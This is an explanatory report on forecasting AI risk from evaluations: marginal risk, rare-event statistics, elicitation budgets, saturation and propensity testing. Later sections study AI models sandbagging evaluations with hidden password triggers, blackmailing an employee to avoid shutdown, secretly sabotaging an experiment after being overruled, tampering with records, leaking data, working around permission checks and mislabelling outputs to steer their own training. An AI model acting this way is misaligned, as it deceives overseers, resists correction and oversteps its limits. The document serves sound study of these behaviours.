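Marginal risk is usually the more useful figure for deciding whether to release one more model, because the decision can't remove risk that already exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk. To estimate it, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical rates, case studies and expert advice to estimate the risk when attackers don't use language models, and then works out how much the models add.

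Demonstrating a capability often provides only weak evidence of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of models that provide accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, when the same information is already on the internet. The paper examined seven studies of how people might misuse models whose weights anyone can download, and found that six did not fully address steps such as estimating existing risk and defences. It concluded that those six studies could not by themselves establish an increase in risk, but not that they were wrong.

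Percentage increases in risk can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. In the worked example, the model with safeguards raises the expected number of successes by 40 percent in both columns, which is an extra 0.0004 a year if attempts are rare and 0.04 a year if they are common.

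The choice of baseline matters as much. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. Suppose each of ten successive models adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster. Each model looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but after the tenth, the yearly risk is 1 percentage point higher than it was before AI. Williams and colleagues worry that companies could let safety standards erode through such small steps. They add that a weaker safeguard can matter even when a competitor's model is just as dangerous, because some harms grow with the number of users and attackers can combine models.

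A developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than an equal share of the total. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes the rough argument that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. That works when the risks are small and independent. If three developers each run an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the total is just under 3 percent, and removing one developer lowers it by about a third. But if each runs an independent 60 percent risk, the total is 93.6 percent, and removing one only lowers it to 84 percent. Each developer could then truthfully say that stopping alone would make little difference, even though together they had made catastrophe very likely. So a low marginal risk can justify one company's decision and still be a poor reason for a government to accept what the whole industry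 is doing.

### When a possibility becomes nearly certain

The earlier calculation for a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts works for any rare event. If an event has probability p on each of n independent uses of a model, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening on each use, the probability that it happens at least once in a billion uses is about 63 percent. The expected number of events is n × p, which is 1 here. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses n × p to approximate the probability, but the approximation is good only when n × p is well below 1.

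Angell and colleagues also observed the effect in real models. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email to get people's banking details, without any tricks to get around the models' training. When they generated one answer per request by always taking the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. These outputs are not yet harms, since somebody would still have to send the email and somebody else would have to fall for it. A forecast of fraud should therefore set n to the number of times people try to commit fraud, which is far smaller than the number of times they use the model.

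The probability also varies between requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) replace (1 − p)ⁿ with the product of 1 − pᵢ over all requests i in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They find that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, which a small test can easily miss. If one request in a million has a 50 percent chance of producing a dangerous answer and the rest have none, a test with 1,000 random requests has only a 0.1 percent chance of including such a request, while a deployment with a billion requests would include about 1,000 of them.

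These results depend heavily on independence. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a hidden flaw exists that would make all billion uses fail. Then the chance of at least one failure is also one in a billion, but if the flaw exists, every use fails. At the other extreme, suppose exactly one use is bound to fail and nobody knows which. Each use then has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, but at least one failure is certain. The expected number of failures is 1 in every case. So p and n alone do not determine how likely harm is, or whether failures would be isolated or happen all at once.

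AI systems have several sources of positive dependence, in which one failure makes others more likely. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* notes that many products rely on the same few models, and other researchers have suggested that this could make them fail together. Attackers can also share what they learn. If one publishes a reliable way past a filter, later attempts are no longer independent, and an average success rate from before the discovery is of little use for predicting how they will turn out.

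Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose Asha knows that an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Ben thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the yearly rate is 10 percent, and a 90 percent chance that the accident is impossible. Both give it a 1 percent chance of happening next year. Over 50 years, however, Asha should put the probability at about 39 percent and Ben at only about 10 percent, because Ben thinks the accident probably can't happen at all. A forecaster who applies the formula to a degree of belief as though it were a known frequency will exaggerate the long-term risk.

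### How much a new finding should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster has estimated the probability of an attack and then learns that a model has passed a dangerous-capability test. Bayes' theorem determines how far the estimate should move:

new odds = old odds × P(finding if the harm will happen) ÷ P(finding if it won't).

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Finding a capability should raise the estimated odds of harm only to the extent that the finding is more likely if the harm will happen than if it won't.

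Suppose the forecaster starts with a 0.1 percent chance that somebody carries out a particular kind of attack with the model's help next year. If such an attack is coming, the model might have a 90 percent chance of passing the test. But many models pass and never contribute to an attack, so the chance of a pass if no attack is coming might be 30 percent. The pass therefore multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the estimate to about 0.3 percent, which is a large relative change but still leaves an attack very unlikely. If the model had failed, the odds would have fallen by a factor of 7, and the estimate to about 0.014 percent. The estimate wouldn't fall to zero because the test might have missed the ability.

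A finding can also raise the probability of harm only so far. The finding cannot be more than 100 percent likely if the harm is coming, so the new probability is at most the old one divided by the overall probability of the finding. A forecaster who gave the model an even chance of passing should therefore at most double their estimate of harm when it passes. If everyone expected a pass, the estimate should rise very little, even if the result sounds alarming.

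This reasoning depends on the starting estimate, and people can reasonably disagree about that when there are few past cases. It still helps to separate disagreement about the starting estimate from disagreement about the evidence. Two forecasters who agree that a test result should triple the odds may end up at 0.3 percent and 3 percent because they started at 0.1 percent and 1 percent, and further argument about the test will not resolve that difference.

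### The appeal to possibility

An appeal to possibility is an argument from "could" to "probably will". The repeated-trials formula makes a version of this argument valid, but only if there will be many chances, they are sufficiently independent, and the probability on each doesn't dwindle. Without the last condition, it doesn't follow that anything that can go wrong eventually will. A disaster with an independent 1 percent chance every year has a 63 percent chance of happening within a century. If the chance starts at 1 percent and halves each year as defences improve, the probability that it ever happens is only about 2 percent.

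A related mistake is to treat "we can't rule it out" as a roughly even chance. A developer may be unable to rule out a virus, a chemical or a computer worm as the means of the first serious misuse of its model. If it gave each a 50 percent chance, the total would be 150 percent, although only one can come first. Ignorance justifies a wide range of estimates, and the base rate is usually a better starting point than 50 percent.

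*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* estimates that the United States spent over a trillion extra dollars on domestic security in the decade after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and argues that this was excessive. It says officials neglected probability by focusing on worst cases and by adding probabilities that they should have multiplied. If an attacker has to clear three hurdles and has a 10 percent chance at each, multiplying gives a 0.1 percent chance of clearing all three, while adding gives 30 percent. But multiplying the average chances can give too low a figure, because an attacker who has cleared two hurdles is probably skilled and so more likely than average to clear the third. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of clearing each hurdle given that the attacker has cleared the earlier ones, and the result may be well above 0.1 percent.

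Unlikely events can still justify precautions, but only on the basis of an estimate of their probability. Knowing only that a harm is possible is not enough, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of 2.5 million deaths would justify almost no inconvenience.

### What a record without harm can establish

The opposite error is to argue from "has not" to "will not". Statistics gives a limit on how much a quiet record can establish. If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives an upper bound on p at the 95 percent confidence level:

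p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

If p were higher than this, a record with no events would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

Ten years without a catastrophe are consistent with a yearly probability of up to 26 percent. A thousand failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3 percent, which might be enough for an attacker who can automate the attempts. A million uses without an accident are consistent with a rate of up to three in a million. At that rate, the next billion uses would cause about 3,000 accidents. These 95 percent confidence bounds do not mean that the true rate is probably close to the maximum, or that there is a 95 percent chance that it is lower. A forecaster's degree of belief should also depend on what they knew before the trials began.

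The bound holds only if the trials resemble the future cases and somebody would have noticed an event. It is easy to count the wrong trials. For example, Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in 133 million unfiltered contractor chats. Dividing 3 by 133 million gives a bound of about one in 44 million per chat. But only chats in which somebody tried to get help with a weapon are relevant to what a determined attacker could have done there. There may have been none, and with zero trials the bound is 100 percent. Imperfect detection also raises the bound, which roughly doubles if a search would catch only half of the cases.

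A clean record is also weaker evidence about a new model than about the old ones, because the trials involved less capable models and perhaps different users. A developer that relies on this record has to argue that these differences do not matter.

### The linking premises

Anyone who infers a probability of harm from a capability relies on further claims, whether or not they state them:

- The model can do in real use what it did in the test, for people with the skills and resources of the likely attackers.
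- A certain number of people will try to cause the harm or, if the threat is an AI system that acts on its own, the system has a certain propensity to cause it.
- The model raises the chance of success above what people could achieve with search engines, textbooks and other models.
- A certain share of attempts will get past the safeguards, and these are not mainly the attempts that the model helps most.
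- Success would cause a certain amount of damage, after allowing for the response of doctors, police and other defenders.
- Attempts and failures are independent, or depend on one another in some stated way.

Errors in some of these premises matter more than errors in others. In the worked example, doubling the success rate with the model's help from 5 to 10 percent raises the expected number of successes per attempt only from 0.014 to 0.019, because the safeguards stop most attackers. A tenfold error in the number of attempts changes the yearly total tenfold. A developer with good safeguards may therefore learn more about the absolute risk by studying who is likely to attack than by measuring the model's abilities more precisely.

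## What tests show about capability

To find out whether its model could help with an attack, a developer has to test the model on a safer task and infer the answer from the results, because it can't let anyone carry out a real attack. The inference depends on how well the task represents the attack and on whether the model performed as well as it could.

### From threat model to judgement

Testers start with a threat model, such as a criminal group using an AI agent to take over a company's network. They then choose a proxy task, a substitute they can run safely and score. For this kind of threat, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated corporate network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* divides the attack into 32 steps, and an agent's score is the share it completes. Someone must then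 judge what the score implies about attacks on real companies.

Each stage can go wrong. A threat model about breaking into networks would miss an AI system whose strength is tricking employees into revealing their passwords. The proxy may be too easy if nobody defends the simulated network. The score may be too low because the testers gave the agent poor tools, or too high because the agent exploited a mistake in the marking. The judgement may rest on little more than opinion, since Ziosi and colleagues find limited guidance on how to use test results in risk models.

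Interpreting Anthropic's biology tests takes a lot of judgement because no formula converts the results into a verdict. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran separate automated tests for known and new weapons, trials with human participants, and sessions in which experts probed the model. In September 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of its threshold for new weapons. Part of its argument was that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This argument is good only if those weaknesses belong to the model itself and would remain with better prompts or tools.

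### Why a failure establishes less than a success

If an agent takes over a simulated network, it can do so at least under the conditions of the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it's also possible that the testers didn't bring out its best performance or that the test is broken, for example because a file the agent needs is missing. The agent may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

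How much a test result establishes depends on two error rates. The miss rate is the chance that a model with the ability fails the test, and the false-pass rate is the chance that a model without it passes. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some ability, and the test has a miss rate of 40 percent and a false-pass rate of 2 percent. By Bayes' theorem, a pass raises the tester's confidence to 97 percent, but a failure lowers it only to 29 percent. If the miss rate were 5 percent, a failure would lower the tester's confidence to about 5 percent. So a failure can be strong evidence of inability if the testers have good reason to think a capable model would have passed.

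### How much better elicitation raises scores

A better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, can nearly double the model's test score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, with a simple scaffold and 62.2 percent with the best public one.

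Computing power matters too. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens per task than testers normally allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and the software summarised their earlier work when it grew too long. The average gains from exceeding the usual budget were:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain (percentage points) |
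|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The figure for mathematics is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models, but the table suggests that no single correction can convert ordinary scores into maximum scores. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large, while HealthBench scores barely rose even with a budget several hundred times larger.

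In cybersecurity the effect is much bigger. AISI measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled human. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models completed tasks of roughly 2 hours 80 percent of the time. With 50 million tokens, they reached the same success rate on tasks of roughly 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first, and these may be the most worrying. Newer models also gain more from extra computing power than older ones, so an allowance for weak elicitation that was adequate last year may be too small now.

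*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for the performance that a motivated attacker could reach with a comparable amount of further training, prompting and computing power. It acknowledges that there is no clear point at which to stop trying to improve performance, because some further improvement is always possible. It considers putting in more effort than any likely attacker would, but finds this probably too conservative. That judgment seems reasonable for a model that the developer can withdraw, but less so for one with published weights, because attackers can keep applying new techniques to it for years.

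One practical check is whether the score is still rising when the test ends. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2,

which estimates how many percentage points a tenfold increase in tokens would add at the current rate. If a model scores 40 percent with 5 million tokens and 43 percent with 10 million, g is about 10, and the test has clearly not found the model's limit. They treat anything below 1 as a plateau. On AISI's collection of short hacking tasks, all ten models they examined were still above that level at 50 million tokens. Even a plateau is only evidence about one way of spending the tokens, since a different scaffold might start the score rising again.

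### Sandbagging

A model could underperform on purpose because it has learned to pursue goals that a low score would help it achieve, or because a malicious developer trained it to fool outside testers. It could also underperform by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues point out that careless attempts to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it, and that training a model not to refuse may replace open refusals with subtly bad answers.

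Psychologists have long used multiple-choice tests to detect faked memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers should score close to chance, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing would produce 10 or fewer right answers only about once in 7,000 tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models that were told to do badly. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the method doesn't catch them. It would also miss any model clever enough to aim for a believable score.

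*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless their input contained a hidden password. One of these, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking tasks, and its password was a small change in the indentation of the text describing its tools. The three models that did not sandbag had distracting habits or other features meant to arouse suspicion. One switched between languages while reasoning.

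A blue team first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their output and examine their internal activity, without knowing which models were which. It classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit for release. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one honest model but lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak, so it ended with two of the five models classified correctly.

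Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The result for Oak's hacking tasks came after the game, because the blue team ran out of time to try this on them. Training on other tasks did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. Training on a correct answer sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

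This is fairly good news for developers, who can report the score after training without settling whether the model was sandbagging. But the training requires correct examples. The blue team was able to take them from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, which will not be possible when the model under test is the strongest available and few human experts can do the task. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. Their study included only ten models across a trial and the final game, too few to estimate how often any method works.

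Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better than reading transcripts, but a habit of using double negatives set off false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews more recent work and finds that probes still perform unevenly across models and are poor at detecting new types of deception. Some models can also notice that they are being tested, which would help them choose when to underperform.

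### Proxy tasks and the abilities that matter

Even an accurate test score may measure the wrong ability. In a capture-the-flag task, a common test of hacking, an agent has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. A solution is guaranteed to exist, and finding the string proves success. A real attacker may have to choose a target without knowing whether it has any weakness, and avoid detection for weeks. Ziosi and colleagues observe that real tasks often have fuzzy goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, and that these features are difficult to reproduce in tests.

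In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve (METR, 2026). But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A forecaster who saw only the software results might have overestimated how well the model could run a research project.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its test of influence campaigns, in which a model plans and runs a covert operation against simulated targets. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But simulated people may be much easier to manipulate than real ones, or harder, and the score alone doesn't show which.

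The best proxy task depends on the claim it has to support. Testers need a task at least as hard as the real one to show that a model can do something dangerous, but an easier task that any model with the dangerous ability could do to show that it can't. A model that can't find an obvious mistake in a complete set of laboratory instructions probably can't guide a novice through the whole procedure. Failing an extremely hard virology exam would be much weaker evidence, because a novice might not need that knowledge.

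This reasoning assumes that tasks that are easier for people are also easier for models, which isn't always true. AISI found that newer models do better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task collection. Testers therefore need several easier tasks, and should check that models known to have the dangerous ability pass them.

### When every model gets full marks

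A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. A top score is still evidence of ability, but it doesn't show the upper limit of that ability because there are no failures from which to infer one.

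Several tests in 2026 were too easy to measure the limits of the newest models. The longest task in AISI's collection of short hacking tasks would take a human 12 hours, and AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at the longest tasks nearly every time. The earlier 14-hour estimate is therefore an extrapolation beyond the tasks. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that with no cap on tokens, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a task length at all. METR intended its 38 tasks to give a quick upper limit on Mythos 5, but they did not give one. Saturation can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that early comparisons made GPT-5.5 look close to the April version of Mythos Preview partly because scores on many of the benchmarks were near the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

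The usual remedy for a saturated benchmark is to write harder tests, which is slow and expensive. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* examines whether a model's solutions to easy problems can be used to predict its performance on hard ones. The study recreated saturation using past models. For each half-year, it treated a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. It then gave several prediction methods only newer models' correct solutions to those questions, and compared the predictions with the models' actual performance on the harder questions.

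The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two solutions and judges which one seems to come from the more capable model. Across 16 models, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. A typical error therefore fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5 on the study's scale of ability. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of the solutions, were not reliably better than the baseline. However, the baseline is weak because it assumes no progress. The advantage of pairwise judging was also statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

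The method also failed on the early-2025 models that were the first trained to reason at length before answering. These models were much better at mathematics than their predecessors, but pairwise judging underestimated them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding their reasoning from the judge only roughly halved the squared error. A safety team using the method at the time would have been falsely reassured just as abilities jumped. The method seems useful for ranking ordinary successors to known models, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to show that a new kind of model falls short of a dangerous threshold.

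### Lower bounds and overstated abilities

Evaluators often treat the worst behaviour they observe in a model as a lower bound on the worst it could do. METR similarly treats its estimates of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete as lower bounds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others, so more work might have produced higher estimates.

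A success in testing sets a lower bound on the worst a model can do, provided the success was genuine and attackers can recreate the conditions. Testers try only some of the possible prompts, tools and kinds of training, so others may produce worse behaviour. The bound doesn't imply that harmful behaviour is more common than the tests suggest.

A model can pass a test without having the capability if it has memorised the answers, as GPT-4 had with the questions about cause and effect. In the earlier example, a pass raised the tester's confidence to 97 percent. If leaked answers increased the false-pass rate from 2 to 30 percent, a pass would raise the tester's confidence to only 67 percent.

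Testers can also give help that attackers would not have. In one version of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct. Retrying then raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 percentage points, compared with 9.3 without this feedback. Such feedback may be realistic in a test of hacking, where attackers can often check each attempt, but nobody can give it for an unsolved problem.

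Generous marking can also inflate scores. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The more generous score overstates what an attacker could get from a model if they can't recognise the good answer.

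### What would justify "the model cannot do X"

No test can show that a model would fail under every possible condition. A developer can, however, support a narrower claim that the likely attackers could not get the model to do X with the resources they are likely to have. The evidence should include:

- Tasks that are easier than X, which the model still fails, and which other models or people with the relevant ability pass.
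- Elicitation at least as strong as the attackers could manage, with budgets large enough for the score to level off.
- Further training on correct examples from experts, using a version of the model that does not refuse.
- Enough attempts to rule out a success rate that would be useful to an attacker.
- A safety margin for improvements that the testers did not find.

The margin should reflect how far better elicitation has raised scores in the past. Suppose an attack would take a skilled human 10 hours, and a test with 2.5 million tokens suggests that a model can reliably handle 2-hour tasks. That fivefold margin would not be enough, because AISI's estimate for the best models rose sevenfold when it allowed 50 million tokens.

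Outside testers can find mistakes that a developer has missed or does not want to find, but their access limits what they can conclude. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR could query the model and see its reasoning for 10 business days. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Most of this information came from the company under review. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that tests limited to a model's outputs detect too little of the risk. The auditing game supports this, since the blue team misjudged four of five models before it was allowed to train them. Outsiders who want to rule out sandbagging should therefore be able to fine-tune the model, perhaps on the developer's computers so that the weights stay secure.

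In November, METR wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. This wording suits the evidence better than "cannot". Capability judgements also need a date, because AISI expects large token budgets to become affordable to more people as prices fall. A criminal group that finds an attack too expensive this year may be able to afford it next year, even if the model has not changed.

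## What a model can do and what it tends to do

A criminal who attacks a company with a model's help has already decided to attack. If the danger is an AI agent acting on its own, the probability of harm depends instead on how often the agent attempts something harmful. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview therefore estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt is to get past monitoring and security.

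A more capable model can pose more risk than a less capable one even if it misbehaves less often. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one that most reliably acted as intended. Yet it rated the risk as higher than for earlier models, though still very low, because the new model was better at working around restrictions and people gave it more autonomy.

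### Rates and opportunities

A propensity test measures how often a model does something in one particular situation. If a model sends a threatening email in 12 of 20 runs, 60 percent is an estimate of the probability of a threat given that situation. It is not the probability that an agent at work in a real company will threaten somebody. A forecaster also needs to know how often the situation arises:

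expected harmful attempts = N × (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …),

where N is the number of tasks, fᵢ is the share of tasks in which situation i arises, and pᵢ is the rate of harmful attempts in that situation.

A hypothetical agent carries out 100 million tasks a year. In two of them, it learns that an employee plans to replace it and finds a secret it could use against that employee. It attempts blackmail in 60 percent of such cases, or 1.2 times a year on average. In 1 million tasks, a permission check blocks the agent, and it works around the check 0.1 percent of the time, or 1,000 times a year. The behavior with the much lower rate produces far more incidents because the agent has more opportunities for it, although one case of blackmail might do more damage than many workarounds.

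Testers can measure p in a simulation, but they have to learn f from how people use the model. The value of f changes when companies let agents read email or work unsupervised for longer. The most dangerous situations may also be the ones that provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic expects that a situation that reliably triggers misbehaviour could also be a good opportunity for serious damage, but that this will be rare.

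### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent pursues its own aim against its user's instructions. The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated scenarios (Fortune, 2025). In the best-known scenario, a model learned from company emails that it was about to be shut down and that an employee was having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail the employee. In other scenarios, models helped with corporate espionage.

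Anthropic emphasised that it had deliberately limited the models' choices. In versions of the scenarios without a threat to the model or its goal, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. That comparison is good evidence that the threats and conflicts affected the models' behaviour, but it can't show how often a real agent would face such a conflict with no harmless option.

Fortune mentioned the limited choices, but it also wrote of "consistent misaligned behavior", which a hurried reader could take to mean that models consistently misbehave. The models would normally refuse harmful requests, and "consistent" meant that models from different developers behaved alike. The researchers thought this consistency pointed to a fundamental risk rather than a quirk of one company's methods. The consistency is evidence against such a quirk, but all the models faced the same scenarios, so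 the design of the scenarios could also explain it.

Anthropic believes the blackmail by Claude models came from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training did not suppress it enough. The company has since reported substantial progress against it in the original scenarios, so the 2025 rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

### The 2026 follow-up

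In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. They wrote scenarios in which an agent could plausibly do harm, and an AI auditor called Petri simulated the rest of the workplace. They revised the scenarios as they searched. Once they found a striking failure, they ran a fixed version 20 times per model. GPT-5.5 classified the results.

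In the sabotage scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on another model, and the project lead overrules it. The agent can then interfere with the experiment, openly or in secret. In the fraud scenario, a founder who is closing a company asks the agent to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. In the leak scenario, the agent finds evidence that its company is exaggerating a model's safety, and the company's leaders tell it to drop the matter. The results for seven of the models were:

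| Model (20 runs per scenario) | Interfered openly | Interfered secretly | Tampered with records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

These results make it hard to talk about a model's overall propensity to misbehave. Grok 4.3 rarely overrode the project lead but nearly always helped the founder tamper with records, while Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. Perhaps a more obedient model is safer with a well-meaning user and more dangerous with a dishonest one. But Opus 4.8 had fairly low rates in both scenarios, so developers may not have to accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

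Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs, but 11 cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 34 and 74 percent, and zero cases in 20 are compatible with a rate of up to 14 percent. They also developed the sabotage scenario largely by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model might only mean that nobody had searched for a version that would lead that model to commit sabotage.

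A memorable transcript can be a poor guide to how often a model does something, as the leak scenario shows. In the main transcript, Opus 4.5 gave a frightened employee evidence and helped word a message to researchers at other companies. In the 20 later runs, Opus 4.5 leaked nothing itself, but the team had revised the scenario by then, and they didn't count this kind of coaching because they had no reliable automated way to score it. Neither the transcript nor the count of zero leaks would be enough for a forecast.

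The labelling experiment is more informative about causes. A model had to label whether another model had complied with an instruction. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that this label would help train future models not to refuse, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 trials. When the prompt attached that consequence to the label "compliant", the error rate fell to 16.7 percent. For Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent. The transcripts and correct labels had not changed, so the stated consequence must have influenced the models' answers. However, a stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, so even this propensity depended heavily on the wording of the task.

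### Anecdotes and existence proofs

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later analysed every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs.

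Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the famous story in which GPT-4 supposedly hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to get past a test designed to block bots, since a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. They also object to studies that lack control conditions. A model told both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down will sometimes disobey one of the instructions. They suggest that researchers check whether the model is just as inconsistent when given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend before calling this self-preservation.

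They accept that models can produce the behaviour seen in the blackmail study but argue that the study reveals relatively little about propensity or about how common blackmail would be in the real world. They point out that the scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. This seems right. The study's control versions address the complaint about missing controls but not this one, because every version took place in the same artificial company.

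The best defence of such studies is that they are meant as existence proofs, which show that a failure can happen at all. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of an AI stock trader that hid its use of inside information. The researchers called their result an existence proof and declined to estimate a likelihood. Random testing will probably miss a rare failure, and if the failure is very harmful, waiting for it to happen in real life is a bad way to learn about it. One genuine example refutes the claim that a model never does such a thing, and gives engineers something to fix. Lynch and colleagues likewise want concrete cases that developers can measure and guard against.

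Summerfield and colleagues anticipate this defence. They compare a single bad transcript to a tennis player wrongly calling an opponent's serve out, which could be cheating or an honest mistake. Nobody can tell which without seeing whether it happens again. They also reject the idea that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. One objection is that the ability to scheme is dangerous whatever a model's propensity. They reply that the risk is of a different order if the model is fully compliant, since people can then tell it what to do. This reply is weaker when the person giving the orders has bad intentions, as the fraudulent founder does.

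When the stakes are high, an existence proof can still be a good reason to add a safeguard that takes little effort or to run a bigger study. But quoting the rate from the contrived scenario as though it applied to ordinary use is misleading.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to meet these criticisms with over 600,000 samples from 23 models. They built 11 simulated settings in which a model could misbehave, for example by suppressing a message recommending that the company stop using it, and varied 12 features of each. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These included a threat of replacement and whether misbehaviour would achieve anything. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions to act independently.

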